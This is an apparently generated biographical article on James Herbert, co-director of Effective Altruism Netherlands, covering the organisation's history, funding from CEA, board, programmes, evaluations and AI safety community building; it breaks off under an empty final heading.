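# James Herbert, co-director of Effective Altruism Netherlands: career, role and collaborators

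## Education, early career and the route into effective altruism

James Herbert is a British community organiser who lives in Amsterdam. Since 2022 he has been co-director of Effective Altruism Netherlands (EAN), the country's national community-building organisation for effective altruism. Community building is paid or voluntary work to bring people into the movement, connect them and help them act on its ideas. Herbert grew up in northeast England, studied liberal arts and then philosophy, and worked as a consultant before becoming co-director. Nearly all the public information about his background comes from Herbert himself, in short profiles and one interview.

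### Effective altruism, CEA and the founding of EAN

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. Herbert defined it in much the same way in *What is Effective Altruism?*, an undated interview with BOAS, an online marketplace that donates its profits to charity. He added that people can do good through their careers, projects or donations. Because money and working hours are limited, effective altruists try to use them where they achieve the most, whoever and wherever the beneficiaries are.

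That requires a common measure of good. Herbert listed several in the interview: lives saved, doublings of income, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY, equal to one year of life in full health) and a similar measure based on people's own ratings of their wellbeing. He said people disagree about which to aim for, and he was not the best person to explain the technical side.

The movement also has a short list of principles, the wording of which has changed. In November 2025, Herbert (2023) noted in *James Herbert's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts, that the introductory essay on effectivealtruism.org now listed scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem the more individuals it affects), impartiality, a "scout mindset" (wanting to see what is true rather than to defend a position) and recognition of trade-offs. The earlier list included prioritisation, impartial altruism,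 open truth-seeking and a collaborative spirit.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the international organisation that runs EA conferences and funds national and local groups, including EAN. *Expression of Interest*, a CEA recruitment notice, describes the aim as a community of students and professionals who act on EA principles, supported by good discussion spaces. On the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Herbert once outlined CEA's work by audience. Outsiders got communications and an online introductory course, organisers got a team that supports groups, and existing members got conferences, the Forum itself and work on the community's health. He thought CEA wanted outsiders to understand EA accurately and was not trying to make more of them aware of it. That part looks dated, since CEA now has staff working on a strategic initiative to grow EA.

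EAN is younger than the effective altruism movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who had worked on basic-income experiments with Dutch municipalities, saw a TED talk by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer in 2015. He later told Singer, in *New Podcast Release*, that the talk led him to found EAN. Hoeijmakers now runs Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. His staff profile there, *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, lists him as a cofounder of EAN. He and Remmelt Ellen ran EAN from the start.

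Ellen and Hoeijmakers (2017) wrote a candid review of their first year. They registered EAN as a charity in January 2017 and launched it on 28 May with an event that Singer introduced and 139 people registered for. They then changed strategy twice. At first they backed volunteer projects, but they struggled to find volunteers who both knew EA well and had the necessary marketing skills. In July they switched to supporting specialised networks, such as those of philanthropists or people interested in AI safety (research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems). Ellen (2017), in *Testing an EA network-building strategy in the Netherlands*, argued that it was better to pick capable people first and let the projects follow from them. The founders hoped to be working with five networks by October but did not reach that number, and they concluded that the Dutch community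 still had too few committed and skilled people to fill them. So they turned to lectures, media work and events to bring more people in.

Money was the other difficulty. In July 2017 Ellen counted himself and Hoeijmakers as full-time employees, but they were still raising funds for their own salaries. They had applied in June for a grant from CEA, which eventually declined. Its staff found the strategy too vague to judge the risks, such as a dilution of EA's ideas, and were unsure whether the two founders were at least as capable as someone CEA would hire. The founders' basic plan for 2018 assumed overheads of about €575 a month, including €300 to reimburse the two of them as volunteers. Hoeijmakers expected to work at least 10 hours a week for EAN and Ellen at least 20, while both earned a living elsewhere.

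EAN eventually became an organisation with paid staff. In *EA Netherlands is hiring a Co-Director (not a joke)*, Herbert (2026) gave much of the credit for that change to Marieke de Visscher, a volunteer and board member who became his co-director.

### From philosophy to consultancy

On effectivealtruism.org, Herbert describes his parents as very community-oriented people who looked for ways to help others through volunteering and their careers. He studied liberal arts in the UK, then philosophy in the Netherlands. He later worked as a consultant on urban socioeconomic development projects and EU-funded programmes. He does not name the universities, the employer or any dates in his profiles, and no reliable public source gives them.

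He came across EA near the end of his philosophy studies, before his consultancy work if his career summary is in chronological order. At the time, he was worried that he had no idea what to do for a living, and he joked that, with a philosophy degree, nobody else knew either. He also worried about the number of problems in the world and how little one person seemed able to do about them. He tried to be a good citizen and neighbour, but he wanted more confidence that he was making a difference.

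Late one night, while procrastinating, he searched Google for how to have the most impact with a career and found 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches which careers do the most good. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. Its research convinced him and gave him a framework for choosing a career by how much it would help others.

Soon afterwards he read Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, a book about what people in rich countries can do for people in extreme poverty, and it turned his attention to donations. He told BOAS that he had thought of saving a life as something for doctors and firefighters. He then learned that a person on a reasonable salary in a rich country is among the top few percent of earners worldwide, and that giving a few thousand euros a year to the right charity can save someone's life. In both tellings, he used the word "empowering"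 or "empowerment" for this.

Herbert's two accounts differ slightly. On effectivealtruism.org, the web search comes first and the book second, while in the interview he said that an idea from the book first got him interested in EA. A careers website could easily have led him to the book, which then won him over. But he gave both accounts from memory while promoting EA to newcomers, so the exact order is only moderately certain.

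He says the community, as distinct from the website and the book, gave him an ability to prioritise. He had been prone to analysis paralysis and found it liberating to meet people who were used to choosing one good thing over another.

### The guide-dog comparison

In the interview Herbert illustrated this kind of choice with an example already well known in EA. Someone with $40,000 to give to help people who are blind could pay to train one guide dog for a person in a high-income country. The same money could treat 2,000 people, at about $20 each, for trachoma, an infection that is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Herbert said that the very best interventions may be a thousand or two thousand times as effective as one picked at random, whereas he used to assume that the best were perhaps twice as good as the average one.

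If that is right, the choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift. Doubling a gift to the guide-dog charity would pay for two dogs, while moving the original gift to trachoma treatment would help 2,000 people.

Singer used a version of these figures in a 2013 TED talk, quite possibly the one that led Hoeijmakers to effective altruism. In 2017 a member of the EA Forum checked the sources in *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, which drew replies from Singer and from a doctor who specialises in infectious diseases. The price given for a guide dog was fairly well supported. Singer's source was an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had collected estimates from guide-dog organisations of between $38,000 and $50,000, including the cost of training the owner.

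The $20 figure is weaker. Ord started from a 2001 figure of $7.14 for surgery on one eye, with a 77% success rate. Two eyes at that rate cost 2 × 7.14 / 0.77, or about $18.50. But this is the price of a successful operation, not the price of saving someone's sight. In advanced trachoma, the eyelids turn inwards and the lashes scrape the eye at every blink, which can eventually blind the patient. Surgery stops the scraping and may improve vision a little, but it mainly prevents blindness, so the 2,000 patients in the example are not blind people who can see again. Singer conceded that he had misspoken in talking of a cure.

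Some of the patients would also have kept their sight without an operation. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had made a rough calculation that 6 to 20 successful surgeries, at $20 to $60 each, avert one case of full blindness. Multiplied out, that is $120 to $1,200 per case. The doctor, who disclosed that she is married to Ord, thought the true number of surgeries was probably closer to 2 than to 10, and was comfortable with a figure of about $100. The choice of figure changes the result a good deal:

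| Basis of the estimate | Cost per case | Cases for $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert's figure, per person treated for trachoma | $20 | 2,000 |
| The doctor's figure, per case of trachoma blindness prevented | about $100 | about 400 |
| GiveWell's rough assumptions, per case of trachoma blindness prevented | $120 to $1,200 | 33 to 333 |
| GiveWell's 2017 estimate for cataract surgery, per severe visual impairment reversed | about $1,000 | about 40 |

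Singer replied that his point would be just as strong if the number were 400, or even 40. That seems correct for a donor choosing between a guide dog and eye surgery. His reply helps Herbert less, because Herbert used the example to support a broader claim about thousandfold differences between interventions, and the more careful figures don't show a difference that large between these two. The $100 figure is the most defensible of the trachoma estimates, but it is a doctor's judgment, not the result of a full cost-effectiveness study.

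By the time of Herbert's interview, this criticism was about five years old and many people in EA were giving up the example. In *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, jefftk (2023) explained that persuaded listeners will ask where to donate, but evaluators had produced no high-quality assessment of a charity that does the surgery. EA speakers had mostly moved to comparisons in which the cheaper option was a well-studied charity, such as comparing what the US will spend to save one of its citizens with the cost of saving a life where that is cheapest. Herbert's other claim holds up well. jefftk put the cost of saving a life through bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation at around $5,000, close to the few thousand euros that Herbert had taken from Singer's book.

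### Appointment in February 2022

Herbert told BOAS that he and his co-director had "started in February this year", but the interview is undated. Two of his remarks help date it: he placed the Occupy movement, which began in 2011, a decade in the past, and he said EAN would launch a new website the next day.

The year was almost certainly 2022. A later post, *Updates from the Dutch EA community* (Herbert, LNE and colleagues, 2023), lists what EAN had achieved since it hired two full-time community builders in February 2022, including a new website. The post does not name the two people at that point, but the month and the number of people match the earlier account, and Herbert has said elsewhere that he became co-director in 2022.

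Herbert said that he and his co-director had concentrated on student groups first, partly because both had been student organisers themselves. *How to kick start 10 university groups in 6 months* describes such a drive at EAN in the first half of 2022 and lists Herbert among the people thanked for comments. Jan-Willem van Putten, who later co-founded the School for Moral Ambition, had been a co-director of EAN before Herbert was appointed.

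## The co-director's job and the people he works with

Two co-directors run EAN together. A volunteer board appoints and oversees them, and contractors, interns and volunteers do much of the remaining work. Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, reviewed the organisation's 2025 and set out its plans for 2026. "Mariekedev" is the username of Marieke de Visscher, Herbert's co-director until 2026. They were the only permanent staff, and each worked four days a week. Together they filled 1.6 full-time posts, serving a community that they estimated at 750 active members and about 16 local groups.

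### What the co-directors do

EAN advertised de Visscher's job in April 2026, and the vacancy text is the fullest public description of the work. The co-directors share a generalist job that covers programmes, finance, personnel and contact with the board, and they divide the tasks according to their strengths. Herbert compared the role to managing a company's products. EAN's "products" are the introductory course (a free multi-week discussion course for newcomers), conferences, a co-working space in Amsterdam and events for senior professionals. The co-directors design each one, test it, measure the results and change it if the evidence supports doing so.

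Applicants needed at least seven years of professional experience and fluent Dutch and English. The successful applicant could work three to five days a week. The gross salary was €50,000 to €70,000 for full-time work, or €40,000 to €56,000 for four days a week.

With so little staff time, the co-directors have to leave some work to others. In *EA Netherland's Theory of Change* (2024), Herbert and de Visscher explained that they relied on local organisers to look after existing community members. EAN concentrated on supporting the organisers and did only a few light things for members itself, such as running a national WhatsApp community and providing a volunteer "trust person". They thought this worked reasonably well and freed them to do things that nobody else would. A volunteer, Jordan Stone, also made the document's diagram.

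EAN hires contractors for more specialised work. In 2025 it used two agencies, Amplify for paid social media advertising and Not So Creative for brand marketing. A third contractor rebuilt the website. He had taken the introductory course several years earlier, then volunteered as a facilitator and built EAN's online course platform. While he was working on the website, a member of the team told him about a job at a major EA organisation, and he applied and got it. Helping people into such jobs is a large part of EAN's purpose.

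Herbert and colleagues reported in 2023 that, since hiring its two community builders, EAN had hosted one intern and employed two people over the summer. It had only recently become a formal employer with its own payroll.

### The budget

EAN spent about €197,000 on its operations in the 2025 grant period, according to Herbert and mariekedev:

| Item | Approximate cost | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
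| Staff | €135,000 | Two co-directors at 0.8 of full time each |
| Monitoring and evaluation | €20,000 | Includes an independent study of EAN's impact |
| Marketing and communications | €18,000 | The two agencies |
| Co-working office | €6,000 | EAN's share of the cost |
| Support for local organisers | €5,000 | Mostly an annual retreat |
| Everything else | €13,000 | Events, outreach and running costs |

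When EAN was a volunteer organisation, its founders planned for overheads of less than €7,000 a year. Most of the difference is pay. If the grant period lasted twelve months, staff costs came to about €84,000 per full-time post. That is above the top of the advertised salary range, but the two figures are compatible because employers pay social insurance and other costs on top of gross salary.

The evaluation budget is about a tenth of the total, which is large for an organisation of this size. It followed from a weakness that the co-directors had admitted in the 2024 theory of change, where they said they were doing "Not well enough" on monitoring and evaluation and had a budget to improve it.

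The total leaves out EAGxAmsterdam, which took place in December 2025. An EAGx is a regional EA conference that a local team organises with money from CEA. A separate CEA grant paid for this one, and the conference cost almost as much as all of EAN's other work.

### Dependence on CEA

Herbert and mariekedev named three main sources of money: CEA's Community Building Grants, CEA's EAGx funding, and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The Community Building Grants pay for staff at selected national and city groups. The Infrastructure Fund helps to pay for the Amsterdam office, alongside fees from the organisations that share it.

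All three are now within one organisation, because EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, became part of CEA in the summer of 2025. CEA receives money for the Community Building Grants from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

In return for the grants, CEA asks EAN for an annual report and 12 case studies of people who dealt with EAN and went on to do something valuable. The review of 2025 summarizes part of EAN's application to renew its grant, so EAN had a reason to present the year well. The review also includes missed targets and events that had not worked.

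In 2026, CEA decided to keep funding the 11 groups in the grants programme, including EAN, but to end most of the help that came with the money. Naomi N (2026) explained in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that CEA wanted to concentrate on products it could scale up. The best groups all worked differently, so CEA had no model to copy elsewhere, and a group's impact depended heavily on the quality of its leaders. CEA stopped its regular check-ins and its retreat for grantees in their existing form, and the groups took over the coordination calls and the shared Slack workspace. EA Funds was to take over grant evaluation later in the year.

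The immediate effect on EAN's budget was probably small. By late March CEA had finished, or nearly finished, its funding evaluations for 2026. It expected no change in the standard groups must meet, and it was raising money for the next few years of grants. It also kept the programme closed to new applicants, so EAN has a place that other national groups cannot currently apply for.

The change may matter more for staffing. Naomi N expected that losing the support would make strong community builders harder to recruit and keep, though she was unsure by how much. She also warned that groups would understand less about how CEA makes funding decisions, and that good ideas could therefore go unfunded. A commenter called pete suspected that CEA was undervaluing encouragement and accountability for group leaders because these are hard to measure. Naomi N's post appeared on 26 March 2026, and EAN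 advertised for a new co-director six days later. EAN had to replace half its management just as its main funder was withdrawing this kind of help. Herbert had four years' experience to pass on, which should have made the loss easier to manage.

A one-third cut would take about €66,000 a year from EAN, more than the roughly €62,000 it spent on everything other than staff. Even if EAN stopped all of that spending, some of the cut would have to come out of the co-directors' pay. EAN's founders had earlier ended up working as volunteers, after CEA turned down their application in 2017.

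Herbert and mariekedev planned to start looking in 2026 for other funders and possible sources of earned income, and they invited direct donations. A larger grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund would not spread the risk much, because that money also comes through CEA. Herbert has since publicly questioned how CEA distributes money across the movement.

### Marieke de Visscher and Ricardo van Mildert

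De Visscher spent more than seven years with EAN, first as a volunteer, then a board member and finally co-director. It is unclear when she became co-director, or whether she was the colleague who started alongside Herbert in February 2022. She and Herbert were publishing together by December 2023. The EA Forum posts listed under mariekedev include the theory of change, the annual strategy for 2024, a guide to AI safety careers, a call for writing and social media contractors, and the search for consultants to evaluate EAN.

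De Visscher also maintained a mind map of EA organisations and resources, which she updated as people sent corrections and suggestions. She once met an architect who did not know how to bring EA into her career. When de Visscher later found a forum post with a document of options, she added the groups from it to the map. She also used the map to answer strangers' questions, such as where to find volunteer work.

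The March 2026 review announced her departure and set a target of having new staff in place by mid-year. Applications closed on 19 April. The handover seems to have taken longer than planned. When EAN advertised for board members that summer, Herbert was still the only co-director, and he said EAN would announce a second one shortly.

Herbert now names Ricardo van Mildert as his co-director. Van Mildert's start date and previous career are unclear. If EAN kept to the requirements in its vacancy, he speaks fluent Dutch and has at least seven years of professional experience. It is too early to judge how he and Herbert have divided the work.

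### Conference teams

Two part-time directors cannot run a conference for several hundred people by themselves, so EAN puts together a temporary team. The Rotterdam student group initiated EAGxRotterdam in 2022, and most of the organisers were members of that group.

EAN paid people to organise its next conference. In *Apply for a paid role on the EAGxNetherlands 2024 organising team*, Herbert and de Visscher announced in December 2023 that, with the help of volunteers, they had secured funding for an event for more than 600 people. They invited applications for freelance roles before choosing a city. In April 2024, Anna Toso opened applications to attend the conference, by then named EAGxUtrecht and scheduled for 5 to 7 July. Her announcements also appear on Herbert's forum page, *James Herbert*, which suggests that they worked on them together. She was presumably on the organising team,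 but her exact role is unclear.

### The board

The board recruits the co-directors and oversees their work. Its members are unpaid, give about five hours a month and meet online in English every quarter. They don't have to live in the Netherlands. Herbert has said he values the board most for its honest, well-explained challenges to EAN's strategy and tactics. The board also occasionally speaks for the organisation. When the newspaper NRC published a critical article about effective altruism, the board wrote the reply.

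In the summer of 2026 it had five members:

- Lisa Gotoh, the outgoing chair, worked on the international governance of AI at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.
- Farshida Zafar, who was also leaving, directed the Erasmus Centre for Entrepreneurship.
- Gert van Vught was co-founder and chief executive of the company Sustainer.
- Nicoll Peracha was executive director of The Mission Motor, a nonprofit.
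- Martijn Klop was a senior programme associate at the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

EAN advertised for up to two new members, one of whom might become chair, with a deadline of 30 August. It wanted people who fully accepted the principles of effective altruism, especially those with experience in nonprofit leadership, marketing, fundraising, AI safety or global health. It is unclear who has joined since.

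Candidates had two or three interviews with the board and the management team, so Herbert helped choose the people who would oversee him. That makes sense for a small charity whose board also gives managers feedback on their ideas, but it makes the oversight somewhat less independent.

Two former board members now have more prominent jobs than they had at EAN. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who co-founded EAN, was a senior researcher at Founders Pledge before he joined Giving What We Can as director of research in August 2022. There he set up the organisation's work on measuring its own impact and assessing charity evaluators. He served as acting and then interim chief executive in 2024, and according to Giving What We Can, the boards voted unanimously that November to give him the job permanently. His staff profile still lists him as an EAN board member, but EAN's 2026 list has him as a former member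 and is more likely to be up to date.

Jan-Willem van Putten served on EAN's board and ran the organisation before Herbert's time. He had earlier spent more than three years at the consultancies OC&C and EY-Parthenon, according to *Jan-Willem van Putten*, a profile by WISE, an education initiative in Qatar. He later co-founded Training for Good, which helps people find high-impact careers in the European Union. In The School for Moral Ambition's *After 10 Years of Writing, It’s Time to Take Action*, the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman recalls meeting him in June 2023, when Bregman was starting the School to move talented people into work on the world's most pressing problems.

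Van Putten became the School's executive director, and a 2026 job advertisement, The School for Moral Ambition's *Program Assistant AI in Europe*, still listed him under that title. The School has since published another advertisement, *Executive Director*, for an executive director to start on 1 January 2027. He may be leaving the post, but the advertisement gives no reason for the vacancy.

Herbert and de Visscher had tried helping people change careers and found that they weren't particularly successful at it. The School was starting around the same time, so they judged that career changers needed EAN's help less. They moved EAN's resources to researchers and practitioners in fields relevant to EA, such as AI safety.

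## EA Netherlands' programmes and their results

Herbert and his co-director began with student groups in 2022, partly because of their background in student organising. Herbert told BOAS that such groups had also done well in other countries and that many students were already wondering how to have a useful career. By the end of that year, the country had gone from one university group to 13 and from one city group to three, according to Herbert and colleagues. EAN then turned to professionals and tried out a careers programme with 30 of them, before it gave up on career changers.

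### Newcomers, organisers and practitioners

In *EA Netherland's Theory of Change*, the co-directors wrote that too few people in the Netherlands were making the most of their chances to do good. They wanted more "highly-engaged" effective altruists, people who take significant action on EA's ideas, whether or not they use the label. Since 2023 they have organised EAN's work around three groups of people.

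EAN calls newcomers "proto-EAs", meaning people who would probably like EA's ideas but have not yet got involved. It reaches them through advertising, the introductory course and events for people outside the movement.

EAN mentors the organisers of local groups individually, holds quarterly meetings for them and takes them on an annual retreat. It supported about 40 organisers in 2025. One group, at a large Dutch technology company, has led hundreds of employees to give more than $850,000 to effective charities in three years.

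EAN supports practitioners, who already apply EA ideas in their work and lives, with conferences, smaller and less formal "unconferences", and the co-working space in Amsterdam. The space has eight desks, and 36 to 39 different people used it each month in the latest grant period. In a September 2025 survey, 24 users rated it very highly and said that working there gave them three extra productive hours a day. That estimate deserves little weight because it is a guess by people who like the space enough to keep using it. But 17 of the 24 had received money from funders associated with EA, so the space seems to reach its intended users.

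For 2024, EAN planned to expand the community, which it estimated at about 700 people, while maintaining its intellectual standards. In 2025, growth became the main aim. The co-directors thought that their programmes worked well for participants but that far too few people found them. They set three objectives: 100 completions of the introductory course, four events for outsiders and an independent evaluation. These were stretch targets, and the co-directors would count achieving 60–70% as a strong result.

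### The introductory course

Instagram accounted for almost no course applications in early 2024, but for between 57% and 73% of them by mid-2025. The typical applicant by then had seen an advertisement there, followed it to EAN's website, read about the course and applied. They then joined a small group with a facilitator, usually online.

Herbert and mariekedev reported 87 completions in 2025, up from 36 the year before. That missed the target of 100 but comfortably passed the 60–70% mark. The growth looks less dramatic over a longer period:

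| Year | Completions of EAN's own course | All introductory courses in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | no figure | 45 |
| 2022 | about 60 (February 2022 to spring 2023) | about 400 |
| 2023 | about 60 | about 300 |
| 2024 | 36 | about 200 |
| 2025 | 87 | about 250 |

Nearly all of the growth in national course completions from 2024 to 2025 came from EAN, as the other providers had about 160 completions in both years. But EAN's own course grew from a low base in 2024, and the national total in 2025 was still well below that of 2022. Small differences between years mean little because CEA's online course may not be counted the same way in every national total.

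Applications rose even faster than completions, from about 93 in all of 2024 to about 100 per quarter in 2025. At that rate, EAN had around 400 applicants in 2025, of whom 22% finished, compared with 39% in 2024. (The co-directors say applications tripled, which would put the 2025 completion rate at 31%.) Some late applicants may have finished in 2026, but the completion rate probably still fell. The co-directors also found it harder to keep attendance up in larger intakes.

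The advertising reached different people, but they still leaned towards EA's values. The share of participants who had heard of EA but never engaged with its content rose from 41% to 64%. Average scores on EAN's application form also rose, from 5.44 to 5.96 for how far people's altruism extends and from 5.11 to 5.68 for how much they care about effectiveness.

Herbert and mariekedev argue that this makes the course's counterfactual effect larger. Many earlier participants had spent more than 50 hours on EA material before they signed up, and would probably have found the community anyway. Their argument seems right and is the best one for the advertising. If the course had used the whole €18,000 marketing budget, each additional completion would have cost about €350 in marketing, which is cheap if even a few of those people change career or give substantially.

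The survey results are harder to interpret. The share of participants reporting a significant increase in effective giving rose from 53% in 2023 to 75% in January 2026, and the share feeling confident that they could make a positive difference rose from 63% to 85%. But if less interested people now leave before the end, those who remain will report bigger changes even without any improvement in the course.

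Meanwhile, participants became less likely to recommend the course. Its net promoter score (the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who give 6 or less) fell from +62 in 2024 to +46 in 2025 and +38 in January 2026. A few people could probably move the score for a single month, so the fall between the two annual averages is more concerning.

### Wide bridge events

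EAN took the idea of a "wide bridge" from Damon Centola, a sociologist who studies how behaviour spreads through networks. Information can travel through a single acquaintance, but Centola argues that people usually adopt new beliefs and habits only after encountering them from several others. Two communities therefore need many overlapping connections before a demanding idea will take hold in both. EAN tried to design events where professionals from a neighbouring field would have several points of contact with EA.

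EAN ran six of these events in 2025, after one in 2024. It aimed for an average of at least 15 people per event, with at least a quarter new to EA. EAN judged only one event successful, the Women's Empowerment Event, which drew 26 people, 54% of them new to EA. EAN hosted it with organisations in global health and women's economic empowerment, which brought their own contacts.

Three co-working days on AI safety drew 44 people in total, but only about four of them (9%) were new to EA. Attendees liked the days, which helped the existing Dutch AI safety community coordinate. A researchers' unconference and an "impact fair" also attracted few people from outside EA.

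EAN judged itself fairly harshly here, since it had beaten its target for the number of events. However, the share of newcomers measures reach, not the repeated contact that Centola's idea depends on. An event full of newcomers who each met one EA member and never came back would score well on EAN's measure and still be a narrow bridge. The best sign that the women's event did more is that at least one partner organisation received over €100,000 through connections made there. Those connections were clearly valuable, but the money doesn't show whether anyone adopted EA's ideas. To find out, EAN would have to ask the newcomers again some months later.

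### The EAGx conferences

EAGxAmsterdam, held on 12–14 December 2025, had 517 attendees, compared with 380 at EAGxUtrecht in 2024 and more than 650 at EAGxRotterdam in 2022. Herbert's claim in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (2026) that EAN had "improved on every metric" since it rebuilt the conference after 2022 is too generous. Attendees reported an average of 10 new connections in both 2024 and 2025, the proportion of women fell from 40% to 35%, and people liked the December date less than Utrecht's July one. Noise also made one-to-one conversations difficult, which is a serious problem because the event exists largely for them.

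The programme was a success. Attendees rated a new format, a short talk followed by a moderated conversation, 4.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for ordinary talks. Herbert credits the programme to a contractor called Ricardo, probably Ricardo van Mildert, now his co-director.

The conference also produced 57 Giving What We Can pledges (26 full and 31 trial), the most at any EAGx up to then. Giving What We Can estimated that these would lead to about $2.9 million in lifetime giving. Adjusted for what people would have given anyway, the estimate is about $436,000.

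The adjusted number is the right one for judging the conference. It is about twice what the event cost, a good result for an event that also had other purposes, although it relies on a forecast of people's behaviour over decades. Despite the record, people in the Netherlands took fewer pledges in 2025 (85) than in 2024 (113). EA Netherlands had aimed the conference at north-west Europe as well as the Netherlands, so some of the 57 were probably not Dutch.

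The published costs are slightly inconsistent. Herbert and mariekedev put the total at about €181,000, or €350 for each of the 517 attendees, but they give the cost per attendee as €387, which implies a total of about €200,000. Herbert's breakdown supports the higher total. He says contractors took about 23% of the budget, and the €46,000 that EAN reported for contractors is 23% of €200,000. He puts venue and catering together at about 70%, which would be €140,000. That is €19,000 more than the €121,000 included for the venue in the lower total, and the two totals differ by the same amount. The lower total therefore probably leaves out some or all of the catering, which would make €387 the better figure.

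Either way, the conference was cheaper per person than Utrecht's €586. Herbert first credited much of this to professional marketing, which he thought had brought in more people to share the fixed costs. Applications had risen from 570 to 906. When a commenter called Joris asked how he knew that marketing was responsible, Herbert answered more cautiously that it probably explained 30–35% of the increase, and possibly anything from 20% to 50%.

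Even that may be high. The Instagram campaign reached about 50,000 people, of whom 709 left their contact details. Herbert assumed that 5–15% of them, or 35 to 105 people, applied. But his follow-up emails produced only about 30 to 40 visits to the application page, and not every visitor would have applied. In the feedback survey, about 2% of respondents credited Instagram and 3% LinkedIn. Some people surely saw an advertisement and applied later by another route, but the lower end of his range looks more plausible than the middle. EAN could check the 709 email addresses against the list of applicants, as Herbert suggested.

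### The Bath evaluation

EAN wanted to know how its programmes change people, how much of the change was due to the programmes and how long the effects take to appear. In *Looking for QuIP evaluation consultants*, Herbert and mariekedev (2025) asked for help answering these questions with a Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), an interview-based evaluation method. They chose Bath Social & Development Research, a non-profit company that grew out of work on development aid in Malawi and Ethiopia, according to the University of Bath's *Putting people at the heart of development assistance*.

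BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* describes the procedure, in which neither the interviewer nor the interviewee knows which programme is being studied. The interviewer asks what has changed in the person's life over a set period, then what caused those changes. Any interviewees who credit the programme therefore do so unprompted. An analyst who did none of the interviews records each causal claim.

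The Bath researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with EAN over the previous three to four years. Twenty said they had become clearer about what makes work impactful and linked this to EAN's activities. Eighteen linked EAN to a concrete change in their career or education, with many moving towards AI safety. More than half had changed how they donate. They gave most credit to feeling part of a community, the introductory course and meeting people in person. Some also described anxiety about the shortage of EA jobs and a "moral burden" from the movement's high expectations.

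This is better evidence than EAN's course surveys, in which people know who is asking and what the organisers want to hear. It is hard to explain 18 unprompted accounts unless EAN contributed to at least some of the changes. The interviews also give a good idea of how it did so.

The 18 out of 24 figure can't be read as a 75% success rate, because QuIP researchers choose interviewees deliberately, to learn as much as possible from a few people. BetterEvaluation warns that the method provides neither average effects nor representative counts. It also has no comparison group. Someone who moved into AI safety after joining EAN may sincerely credit EAN, but might have made the same move a year later through 80,000 Hours or an online course. So the study leaves EAN's question about how much credit it can take mostly unanswered. EAN could get a better answer by randomly offering course applicants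 a place either immediately or several months later, then comparing the two groups before the second one starts.

The findings helped shape the plan for 2026, which the co-directors summed up as "Build the room before we fill it." Most of the introductory course is online, and the co-working space is EAN's only regular in-person activity. EAN therefore planned to try an in-person course in Amsterdam, hold more events at the office and schedule community gatherings for when courses finish. It also wanted to repeat the women's event.

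EAN's numbers support this plan. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed the Dutch population for EAN, and early results suggest that 0.5–1.5% of people really know of EA, which the co-directors calculate is 89,000 to 267,000 people. Only about 750 are active in the community, and about 300 of those joined during the latest grant period. If the earlier estimate of 700 members counted the same kind of person, at least 250 people must have stopped being active since then. Both estimates are rough, but EAN seems to have at least as much trouble keeping people as finding them.

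### AI safety

EAN's AI safety work goes back to 2022, when it held a retreat for people interested in the subject. A WhatsApp community that began there had 115 members by November 2023. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023), published that month, describes the first regular meetings between the country's AI safety groups. Most of the participants were university groups, but campaigners also took part, including PauseAI, which wants a pause in the largest AI training runs.

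The local groups had taken 162 people through an introductory AI safety course. Those people then had few jobs or projects to go on to, and few senior researchers to learn from. The forum planned working groups on these problems, but by the second meeting members clearly had no time for them and would probably just share information instead.

EAN has since tried to help people after they finish the course. In *EA Netherlands' guide to AI safety careers*, Herbert, mariekedev and HenningB (2025) introduced a guide that EAN volunteers had written for people who want to work on AI safety without leaving the Netherlands or the EU. The volunteers acknowledge that the most impactful jobs are often in the US or Brussels, and concentrate on how to build useful skills and experience closer to home.

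The retreats seem to have had more effect. Aithos, an AI safety research organisation, came out of the 2024 retreat. At a national retreat, a computer science graduate heard a talk by someone who had gone into EU AI governance, and then won a place on a policy fellowship that led to a research job. A mathematics graduate who became an AI safety researcher said he probably wouldn't have changed direction without the co-working space and the community around it. EAN chose these stories to illustrate what its members do, so they don't show how common such outcomes are.

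In March 2025 the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) invited people to express interest in founding an organisation called AIS Netherlands. Herbert was one of the invitation's seven co-signers. The founding director would run courses, give career advice, set up policy fellowships and support the existing groups. ENAIS hoped to offer €45,000 to €78,000 a year but had not yet secured the money. It said it might instead help the best candidates apply for their own funding.

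AIS Netherlands does not seem to have opened under that name, but by March 2026 Herbert and mariekedev had listed a Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS) among the new organisations to come out of the community. DNAIS launched at an evening event it hosted with EAN and the course provider BlueDot Impact, as advertised in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. A BlueDot employee had also co-signed the ENAIS notice. The timing and the people involved make DNAIS the most likely successor to the plan, but the two could have separate origins.

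Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN) also has a national role. Its director, Alexander Müller, calls it "the national AI safety organization". It began in Groningen, has added chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam, and has taught more than 100 students. It has advertised for a paid course facilitator in Utrecht on effectivealtruism.org's *Opportunities Board*. Müller lists DNAIS as a collaborator, so SAIN and DNAIS are separate organisations that work together. SAIN already does some of what ENAIS wanted from AIS Netherlands, especially the teaching.

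EAN still provides a place to meet. PauseAI chose EAN's Amsterdam office for a planning meeting of its Dutch chapter. It advertised the meeting in its *2026 Kickstart* and opened it to anyone interested in AI safety.

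## His public arguments about the effective altruism movement

Herbert writes often on the EA Forum, mostly in short posts and comments and usually in a personal capacity. He wants EA to be larger and more democratic, and to spend less time on internal discussion.

### Effective altruism as social change

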